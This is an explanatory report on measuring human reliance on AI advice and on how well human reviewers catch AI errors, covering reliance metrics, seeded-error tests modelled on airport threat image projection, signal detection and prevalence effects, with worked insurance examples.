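Suppose an assessor first puts a repair at £4,000, the AI suggests £6,000 and she settles on £5,500. The weight she gives the AI's advice is 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way to its figure. Whether she should have moved depends on the true cost of the repair.

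RSR is often imprecise because it depends on cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, which may be rare. The assessor's 0.40 comes from ten claims, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. If an AI is right on 95% of claims and assessors working alone would be right on half of the rest, an organisation needs about 4,000 ordinary claims to collect 100 such cases, though it can collect them faster by planting wrong advice.

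### Why agreement can rise when nobody has changed

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *f* the share of its correct advice that people follow, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that they follow. Then

agreement = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The assessor follows 75 of 80 correct recommendations, so *f* is 93.75%, and 16 of 20 wrong ones, so *w* is 80%. Her agreement is 0.80 × 93.75% + 0.20 × 80% = 91%. If the supplier ships a model that is right 95% of the time, and she follows correct and wrong advice at the same rates, her agreement rises to 0.95 × 93.75% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 93%. The increase comes entirely from the model's higher accuracy, though a manager might misread it as a sign that she has become less critical.

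Her final accuracy rises from 79% to about 90%, but she is now five points less accurate than the AI instead of one. Per hundred claims, she corrected 4 of the old model's errors and rejected 5 of its correct answers. With the new model, she corrects 1 error and rejects about 6 correct answers, because it makes fewer errors and gives more correct answers. People should probably follow a better AI more often, so fixed rates of agreement are not ideal either.

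Agreement can also stay the same while behaviour improves. If the assessor followed 77 of the old model's 80 correct recommendations and 14 of its 20 wrong ones, she would still agree with it on 91 claims, but her accuracy would be 83%. An organisation that tracks reliance over time should therefore report *f* and *w* separately, along with the AI's accuracy.

### Three ways to classify the same decisions

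Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments in their review into three views of reliance. Ten of the experiments take the traditional view, in which researchers compare the advice with the person's final decision and don't need to know what the person decided before seeing the advice. The weakness of this view is that the assessor's 16 cases of over-reliance include 10 that she would have got wrong without the advice.

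Ten more experiments use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only the cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. This leaves 30 of the assessor's claims, and for these RAIR and RSR show whether the advice changed her mind for better or worse.

The remaining two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It gives all eight combinations a name and concentrates on whether the technology pushes people towards good or bad decisions. The names take some getting used to, since a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is "beneficial over-reliance". Casolin and colleagues set out its two odds ratios, in which *N* is the number of all cases:

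algorithmic aversion = [wrong answers kept / (*N* − wrong answers kept)] ÷ [switches to right / (*N* − switches to right)]

automation bias = [switches to wrong / (*N* − switches to wrong)] ÷ [right answers kept / (*N* − right answers kept)]

"Kept" here means kept despite contrary advice from the AI. The assessor's algorithmic aversion is (5/95) ÷ (15/85), or about 0.30. A value below 1 means that she accepts good advice more often than she resists it. Her automation bias is (6/94) ÷ (4/96), or about 1.5, so she also accepts bad advice more often than she resists it. RAIR and RSR show the same pattern and are easier to explain.

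RSR can stay the same while an assessor loses skill, which is a serious problem for an organisation worried about deskilling. Suppose the assessor loses some skill over a year, and now both she and the AI are wrong on five of the ten claims that only she used to get right. If she holds firm on two of the remaining five, her RSR is still 0.40. But she now follows 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 16, and her final accuracy falls from 79% to 77%. Traditional over-reliance rises from 80% to 90%, but that doesn't show whether she lost skill or became more deferential. The accuracy of her first decisions does show a loss of skill, because it falls from 70% to 65%. It therefore makes sense to report RSR, over-reliance and first-decision accuracy together.

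Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from people with no stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mainly crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Researchers have also mostly studied single sessions, so they know little about how reliance changes as people get used to a system. The formulas also apply to experienced assessors, but typical values from these experiments are a poor guide to what an insurer should expect.

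### Relying too much and failing to tell good advice from bad

The assessor did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But 16 of her 21 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same apparent contradiction in published experiments. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

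Their framework treats each final decision as a choice between the person's first decision and the AI's advice. It compares the person's result with three others:

- The baseline is the best result from always following the same one of the two. The assessor would get 70% by always following herself and 80% by always following the AI, so her baseline is 80%.
- The benchmark is the best result from choosing between the two case by case, using all the available information. If she could always tell which was right, she would get 90%, since both are wrong on ten claims.
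- The constrained benchmark is the best result for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as she does. She follows it in 21 of 30. A perfect chooser who had to do the same would follow it on the 20 claims where it is right and one where it is wrong, and would get 89%.

The assessor therefore loses 90 − 89 = 1 point by relying too much on the AI and 89 − 79 = 10 points by failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss and divide each by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 10 points, which gives 0.1 and 1.0. This assessor needs to know when the AI tends to be wrong. A warning to be more sceptical would help her little, because she already follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, close to the ideal of 67%.

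A 90% benchmark is optimistic because it requires the information on each claim to be enough to show who is right. Suppose 15 of the disagreements are on motor claims, where the AI is right 13 times, and 15 are on flood claims, where it is right 7 times. If the type of claim is her only clue, her best policy is to follow the AI on motor claims and her own judgment on flood claims. She would then be right in 13 + 8 = 21 disagreements and on 81% of claims overall. Guo and colleagues therefore give methods for calculating upper and lower limits for the benchmark.

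Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered questions from the Law School Admission Test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They found that most of the loss in performance came from participants accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Participants also followed the AI more often than was ideal, which the original researchers suspected was because of explanations, but this excessive reliance lowered performance very little.

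In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering their own view. An organisation can do the same calculation before it invests in human review. If a perfectly rational reviewer would be barely more accurate than the AI, real reviewers have little chance of improving on it.

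Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make a similar distinction between the quantity and the quality of reliance. Their method needs no first decision. In yes-or-no tasks, when agreement *A* is higher than the AI's accuracy *p*, final accuracy must lie between *p* + *A* − 1 and 1 + *p* − *A*. With *p* at 80% and *A* at 91%, that is anywhere from 71% to 89%. Quality, *Q*, is the position within this range:

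*Q* = (79 − 71) / (89 − 71) = 0.44

In this situation *Q* is the share of overrides that were right, four out of nine. The AI's accuracy can affect *Q*, although Schoeffer and colleagues write that it doesn't and recommend *Q* for comparing studies with different AIs for that reason. Someone who overrides at random, but less often than the AI errs, would score about 0.20 with an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.05 with one that is right 95% of the time. A *Q* of 0.20 can therefore mean guesswork with the first AI and some discernment with the second.

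Another of their results is that, in a yes-or-no task, people who override an AI more than twice as often as it errs are certain to do worse than the AI alone. Managers can use this as a quick check. If the AI is right on 95% of claims, a team that overrides it on 12% will do worse even if it corrects every AI error, because it will also overturn correct answers on at least 7% of claims.

Experiments with explanations show that greater reliance on AI advice can look like better judgment of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased overall appropriate reliance. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct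 advice from incorrect.

Casolin and colleagues report a similar result from Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations that highlighted important features raised RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, with 274 people, no style of explanation improved any form of reliance, and explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance in other experiments. Adding explanations may therefore not help an organisation's reviewers catch errors.

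### When the two-step protocol does not fit

#### Asking for a first decision changes behaviour

Tests that ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice may make them look less dependent on the AI than they are in ordinary work. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and they have also had to think about the case. Buçinca and colleagues required people to decide first in 2021 as one of several ways to reduce over-reliance. The effect may not always be large. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who predicted before seeing the AI's advice and those who saw it immediately.

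An organisation can measure how deciding first affects its own staff by asking for a first decision on a randomly chosen tenth of cases. Suppose assessors follow 80% of wrong advice in ordinary work but only 65% when they have to decide first. The RSR from the two-step cases then reflects more careful work than usual. The organisation might also keep the extra step, at least for expensive claims.

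#### There is no first decision

Many AI systems show their answer as soon as the case opens. The organisation can still calculate how often people follow correct and wrong advice. For yes-or-no decisions it needs only three figures, the AI's accuracy, agreement and final accuracy:

correct advice followed, as a share of all cases = (AI accuracy + agreement + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

The assessor followed correct advice in (80 + 91 + 79 − 100) / 2 = 75% of cases. By subtraction, the assessor followed wrong advice in 16%, rejected correct advice in 5% and rejected wrong advice in 4%. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a free tool that solves the same equations.

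To estimate RAIR and RSR as well, the organisation can hide the AI's answer on a random sample of claims while still recording it. Let *u* be the share of claims that people get right with the answer hidden, and *a* the share they get right when they see it. Then

RAIR ≈ (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*), for claims on which the AI is right

RSR ≈ *a* / *u*, for claims on which the AI is wrong

When the AI is right, the assessor gets 75% right without it and 93.75% with it, so RAIR is 18.75/25 = 0.75. When the AI is wrong, she gets 50% right without it and 20% with it, so RSR is 20/50 = 0.40. These match the two-step results because seeing the AI's answer never makes her abandon a right answer that they share, or reach a right answer when both are wrong. If either happens often in practice, the estimates will be off. Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that infers people's reliance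 without asking them for a first decision, and checked its predictions in experiments on classifying everyday images.

#### Nobody knows the right answer

Experts can establish the right answer for a sample of cases, provided they see neither the AI's answer nor the assessor's. The sample must include cases in which the assessor accepted the advice. Checking only the nine recommendations she rejected would miss all 16 AI errors she accepted. The organisation could check all nine, plus 30 chosen at random from the 91 she accepted. If 5 of those 30 were wrong, it would estimate that she had accepted about 15 errors (5/30 × 91).

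When experts disagree on some cases, the results are worth calculating both with and without them. Some correct answers emerge later, for instance when a claimant wins an appeal. But people appeal against refusals more often than they complain about payments, so appeals alone are a biased sample of decisions.

#### People edit the output

People often rewrite a language model's draft instead of accepting or rejecting it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the existing measures mainly for tasks with fixed right answers and have barely explored what should replace them for generative AI.

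One workable substitute is to break the draft into statements that someone can check. Suppose the AI drafts a letter to a claimant with 20 factual statements, 18 right and 2 wrong. If the assessor corrects one of the wrong statements but accidentally introduces an error into one of the right ones, she has corrected 1 of 2 errors and kept 17 of 18 correct statements. Over many letters, these figures show how she treats correct and incorrect output. To catch omissions, the organisation should list in advance what a complete letter must contain.

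Tone and reasoning are hard to classify as correct or incorrect, so graders can instead score the AI's draft and the final version without knowing which is which. The amount of editing is a poor measure because an assessor can rewrite every sentence of a letter and still leave the wrong payment in it.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

The assessor did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, which is typical of published experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval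 −0.39 to −0.07).

In the experiments behind this average, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better at a task than the AI may also be better at judging when to use its advice, though the comparison across experiments cannot prove that this explains the difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval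 overlaps the earlier one, so the shortfall has not clearly grown.

The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It also slightly understates how well the combination does. When the person and the AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, and the combination is compared with that higher score. The researchers checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, although a separate AI agent from another model family also audited samples. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average does not predict what will happen in a particular workplace.

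The newer results give less support to the idea that combinations of people and AI do best where people are stronger. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the people were. When people are stronger, beating both partners means beating people alone, so if the idea were right, that comparison should have shown a clear gain.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this an exploratory finding that needs controlled experiments. The example is consistent with it, since the AI was much better on disputed motor claims and the assessor slightly better on disputed flood claims. Letting the AI decide the motor claims and the assessor the flood claims would get 81% right, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 79% for the assessor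 reviewing the AI's advice on every claim.

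## How a seeded-error test works

An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so an organisation may wait a long time to learn whether its reviewers would catch one. Planting errors in the output they review lets the organisation find out sooner. Whoever plants the errors also knows in advance what the reviewers should find.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft its decision letters to claimants, and five reviewers check 2,000 of these letters a quarter before they go out. The insurer wants to know what share of the AI's errors the reviewers catch.

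### Planting the errors and taking them out again

The insurer first collects real mistakes its AI has made. Some come from reviewers' past corrections. Experts find others that reviewers missed by checking a random sample of drafts, and a few more come from complaints and appeals. Someone records each error's type, such as a wrong amount or a missing appeal deadline, and how hard it is to notice.

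The insurer then plants errors of the same types and difficulty, in roughly the same proportions, in letters that are otherwise correct. The AI's own past mistakes, moved into new letters, are often the most realistic seeds. A second expert should check that each seed is an error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, automates part of this check and replaces any planted error that fails the automated part. It also grades each error as subtle, clear or blatant, and includes an error-free copy of every paper to measure false alarms.

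With 40 seeds in 2,000 letters, the seeding rate is 2%. Software should spread the seeds randomly across reviewers, days and times of day, because people may check more carefully on a quiet morning than late on a Friday. Reviewers work with their usual screens and tools. A flag counts as a hit only if it identifies the planted error, so a reviewer who objects to a letter's tone but overlooks the wrong amount has missed the seed.

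When the reviewer has finished with a letter, the software reveals the planted error and shows the letter without it, which the reviewer then checks like any other letter. This second check is needed because someone who finds the planted error in the first paragraph may stop reading and miss any real mistake the AI made in the fourth.

The insurer can't rely on reviewers to remove the seeds, because if they catch 70%, the other 12 would go to claimants. The software should plant errors only in copies of letters and block those copies from being sent, whatever the reviewer decides. Before each day's letters go out, someone compares the lists of planted and removed seeds and holds the letters if they differ.

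Reviewers should hear which errors they missed, and managers should see which types are missed most often. The planted errors must be left out of any figures on the AI's own accuracy. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures also applies, because reviewers who mistake planted errors for the AI's own could start rejecting good drafts. Revealing every planted error and publishing the AI's real error rate separately should reduce this risk.

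Seeded-error tests can work during a hospital's normal operations. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had consented to the study but did not know which cases were tests. The researchers gave the cases invented names and identity numbers and blocked them from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case.

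### Fictitious weapons at airports and test samples in laboratories

Airports have tested their X-ray screeners with planted images for decades. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If the screener doesn't respond to a projected image in time, a message tells them they missed it.

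According to Buser and colleagues, the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in the United States, based on monthly performance.

Clinical laboratories in the United States take a different kind of test, described in *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) by CMS, the federal agency that oversees them. An approved outside programme sends each laboratory five samples for each type of test, usually three times a year, and grades its answers. The staff who normally test patients' specimens must test these samples on the same equipment and the same number of times. They may not send a sample to another laboratory, even if they would send a patient's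 specimen there, and they may not discuss results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that sends a sample away can lose its certificate.

CMS expects a laboratory to investigate even one wrong answer out of five. A laboratory that fails must also review patients' results from the same period, and one that keeps failing may have to stop offering the test. The insurer could review its past work in the same way. If the team misses most seeds of one type in March, someone should recheck the letters sent that month for that type of error.

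The laboratory samples arrive with instructions and a deadline, so staff know they are being tested. The rules limit special treatment, but staff can still concentrate harder than usual. A good result shows that the laboratory can do the work properly, while threat image projection comes closer to showing how carefully people work on an ordinary day.

### Whether a score describes an individual

Managers will want to know which reviewers are good at catching errors, and airport data show how many seeds it takes to tell. Researchers measure how well a test distinguishes between people by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person.

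Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that screeners' scores were much more consistent for checked baggage than for cabin baggage. Among 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people never exceeded 0.58, even with months of data. Among 74 checked baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six months or more. The cabin images were so easy that almost everyone scored highly, so there was little difference between people to measure. The software also placed cabin threats at random in real bags, so some screeners got harder images than others.

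Buser and colleagues later analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. On average, a screener had to see 125 images within six months for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, as average scores went up and screeners became harder to tell apart. By then, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any of them had seen.

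The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, and it fitted the airport's data well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If 125 seeds give a reliability of 0.7, then 40 seeds (*k* = 0.32) give about 0.43. The insurer's five reviewers see only about eight of the 40 seeds each, so the reliability of an individual score is about 0.13. The insurer can therefore draw conclusions about the team but not about any one reviewer. These figures would be higher if the reviewers differed more in skill than the screeners did. Evans and colleagues also had only about eight test cases per radiologist, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer.

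A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial images. Buser and colleagues checked for this by comparing screeners' scores on projected images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners detected 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Projected images can therefore be used to rank screeners or show change over time, but a screener who finds 90% of them can't be expected to find 90% of real threats.

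### How much 40 seeds can show

If the team catches 28 of the 40 seeds, its hit rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 82%.

Two quarters later the team catches 22 of 40, or 55%. The drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 6. If the team's true catch rate had stayed the same, two quarters would still differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 55%, the insurer would need about 160 seeds in each period. At its present rate, each period would take a year, and the AI may also have changed by then.

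The insurer can plant more seeds, wait longer for results or make its comparisons more precise. Giving the two quarters equally difficult sets of seeds removes one source of measurement error. A cumulative-sum chart, like the one for the Japanese endoscopists, could reveal a persistent decline before the end of the year.

### Reviewers who can't tell and reviewers who won't flag

People can raise their hit rate by flagging more items. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin baggage screeners never raised the alarm on bags without a projected image, while others did so on as many as 19% of them. A few of those alarms may have been for real threats, but differences this large mean that a high hit rate can come from raising the alarm more readily.

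The insurer therefore needs the false-alarm rate as well. An expert checks whether each flagged letter really was wrong. Of the 2,000 letters, 40 contain seeds and perhaps 20 contain the AI's own errors, which leaves about 1,940 sound ones. The figure of 20 is an estimate, but an error of ten letters would hardly change a rate calculated from nearly 2,000.

Signal detection theory treats each letter as giving the reviewer some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for faulty letters. The reviewer flags a letter when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty letters and for sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, shows where the reviewer has put the threshold:

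*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A *d*′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty letters from sound ones. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag letters, and a negative *c* means the reviewer is quick to flag them.

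| | First quarter tested | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds flagged | 28 of 40 (70%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Sound letters flagged | 194 of 1,940 (10%) | 89 of 1,940 (4.6%) |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The team is as good as before at telling faulty letters from sound ones, but it now needs more evidence before flagging a letter, perhaps because managers complained about unnecessary flags or the queue grew. The drop in false alarms is far too large to be chance, which helps in interpreting the lower hit rate. A course on recognising errors would probably not help, because the reviewers haven't become worse at recognising them. If false alarms had stayed at 10% while hits fell to 55%, *d*′ would have dropped to 1.4, and a loss of skill or attention would be the more likely explanation.

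With only 40 seeds per quarter, the change in *d*′ could be anything from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of the same size, so the table doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound letters. If the spreads differ, a change of threshold alone can alter *d*′ somewhat.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite. The usual correction, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, replaces 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items. A team that caught all 40 seeds would be scored at 98.75%. The word "sensitivity" can also mislead, because medical papers usually use it to mean the hit rate, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

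### Estimating how many errors remain

The seeds also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's own errors got past the team. Ecologists count fish in a lake by similar reasoning, from the share of marked fish that turn up again in a later catch. If reviewers find the same share of natural errors as of seeds, then

natural errors in total = natural errors found / hit rate for seeds

In the first quarter, the team caught 70% of the seeds and 14 natural errors. So there were about 14/0.70 = 20 natural errors in total, and about 6 remain in letters that have gone out. For this estimate to hold, an expert needs to have confirmed that the 14 were real errors, because false alarms would inflate the total.

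This estimate has a wide margin of error because the hit rate comes from only 40 seeds and chance also affects how many of the natural errors reviewers find. A rough 95% range for the number of natural errors remaining is zero to about 13.

The assumption that seeds and natural errors are equally hard to find matters even more. Suppose the seeds are easier, and the team catches only 40% of natural errors. The 14 natural errors it found would then imply 35 in total, so 21 would remain instead of 6. The insurer couldn't detect this from the seeding results. It could check by having experts reread a random sample of the approved letters, but the sample would have to be large because the errors are so rare.

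A test that tracks change in people's error detection needs somewhat different seeds from one that estimates how many errors remain. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that test designers consider removing the easiest and hardest items, because items that everyone finds or everyone misses don't distinguish between people. But if the AI makes some errors that nobody notices, removing the hardest seeds would make the estimate of remaining errors too low.

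### Why rare errors are missed more often

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change how people search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images and missed a larger share of the tools when few images contained one. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues note that in later experiments miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30% or 40% only because targets became rarer.

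Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed 30% of the cancers inserted into their normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the inserted ones. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The readers also knew that no patient was waiting for a laboratory result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, which would make the difference harder to explain without prevalence. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners also miss rare targets.

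Most of the effect comes from the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations). They found no reliable change in *d*′. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a possible sign of publication bias.

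Without seeds, about 1% of the insurer's letters would contain an error. With 40 seeds, about 3% do, so reviewers see errors three times as often. If this makes them readier to flag letters, the measured hit rate of 70% is higher than it would be without seeding, and a one-off test overstates how well they catch errors in normal work. If the insurer keeps seeding permanently, the higher rate is the normal rate, and seeding is part of the safeguard. The insurer can estimate the effect by seeding 1% of letters in some weeks and 4% in others, chosen at random, and comparing hit rates on equally difficult seeds.

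Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes, and one search in ten contained a T. When 50 searches with a known T and feedback were added to 250 real ones, students detected more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. An earlier series of experiments tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, those bursts also increased false alarms.

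When Becker and colleagues' participants searched for two different letters, the planted searches mainly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. If this carries over to reading, an insurer that plants only wrong amounts may make its team better at finding wrong amounts but not other errors. A type of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

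Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards reluctance in studies that gave feedback after every decision, probably because most of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. The insurer would do better to give reviewers feedback on seeds and real errors than to confirm each sound letter.

Nearly all of this research concerns pictures, and the effect may be smaller or reversed for some kinds of reading. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As clear examples became rarer, people began to include milder ones. A reviewer deciding whether a letter is "misleading" might likewise start to flag harmless wording once seriously misleading letters have almost disappeared.

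### Building seeds as hard as real errors

People who write seeded errors tend to make them too easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The AI models found the first set so easily that the test could not distinguish one model from another. Litvak made the errors harder to find by deleting text as well as altering it, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

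The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, which left open the possibility that they had selected favourable results.

An omission is hard to notice because every sentence on the page can be correct, so the reviewer has to know what should have been there. Litvak tested AI systems, so the results don't show how often people miss omissions, but people who read a fluent draft from top to bottom face the same difficulty. If an insurer seeds only wrong figures and misquoted clauses, it won't learn whether its reviewers notice when a letter leaves out the claimant's right to appeal.

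Splitting the insurer's seeds by type shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 40 seeds were 30 wrong statements and 10 omissions, and the team caught 27 of the wrong statements and 1 of the omissions. The overall hit rate is still 70%. The 14 natural errors the team found were 12 wrong statements and 2 omissions.

| Type of error | Hit rate for seeds | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
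|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 90% | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Omissions | 10% | 2 | 20 | 18 |

The estimate of remaining errors rises from 6 to 19, of which 18 are omissions. A hit rate based on one catch in ten is very uncertain, so the insurer should plant more omissions rather than treat the 18 as a count. If nobody catches any seeds of some type, the hit rate for that type is zero and the formula gives no answer. Litvak considers the same kind of correction for the planted-error benchmark and explains why it would probably not work yet.

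Litvak's test also has weaknesses that anyone building seeds should avoid. Nobody checked all 100 errors by hand, and another AI model decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error, with only a few of its decisions checked. The test did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125, so the best may have done better partly because it comments more readily. Litvak also spread the errors evenly over categories, though nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. An insurer can estimate this for its own AI's drafts by counting the errors in a random sample.

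### Recognisable seeds, covert tests and escaped errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeds instead of finding errors. Buser and colleagues cite a study at one airport in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. In their own study, the airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the average score still rose, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at detecting threats or had seen the same images before. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

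An insurer can similarly test its seeds by asking experts to separate them from natural errors without being told which are which. If the experts do much better than guessing, the seeds are recognisable. If the team catches seeds it has seen before more often than new ones of equal difficulty, that suggests reviewers remember them. Obvious clues that an error is planted include a claim number in an unusual format or a typing style that the AI never uses.

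Seeded errors in a review queue test only the review. Covert tests at airports also cover the manual search of bags and passengers, which is one reason Buser and colleagues don't regard projected images as a substitute. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may also come to assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was present. The insurer could run a covert test by having someone outside the company submit an invented claim with documents likely to mislead the AI. This would show whether anyone handling the claim notices the problem before payment. Covert tests take more effort than seeding, so there will be few of them, but the insurer can compare their results with those from seeding.

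In either kind of test, reviewers should know that errors are being planted and agree to it, but not know where the errors are. If knowing this makes them more careful, planting errors in every quarter keeps the effect constant over time.

A seed that escapes could do real harm, such as telling a claimant that they have no right to appeal. Even if the block fails for only one seed in a thousand, an insurer that plants 160 seeds a year has about a 15% chance of letting at least one out each year. Using invented claimants greatly reduces the harm, because no real person would receive an escaped letter. Where a planted error could injure someone before anyone withdrew it, such as a wrong dose in a hospital's live prescribing system, the test should use a simulation or past cases.

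## How often people catch an AI system's errors

Researchers who give people wrong AI output can measure the share of errors people catch, or compare how well people do with wrong advice and with no advice. They can also follow people for months to see whether they catch more or fewer errors as they get used to the system. The results of these different measures are easy to confuse. For example, someone who catches only a third of an AI's errors may do no worse than they would have without the advice, if they would have got the other cases wrong anyway.

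### Defects in code written by an AI agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, which wrote its code directly into their file. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and all said they had at least basic Python skills, but the researchers did not specifically recruit professional developers. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third.

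Participants could finish a task only when the code passed a set of automatic checks. A visible failure made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem, so nobody could overlook it. Code with a silent defect passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could look for defects by reading the code, running it on their own examples or questioning the agent.

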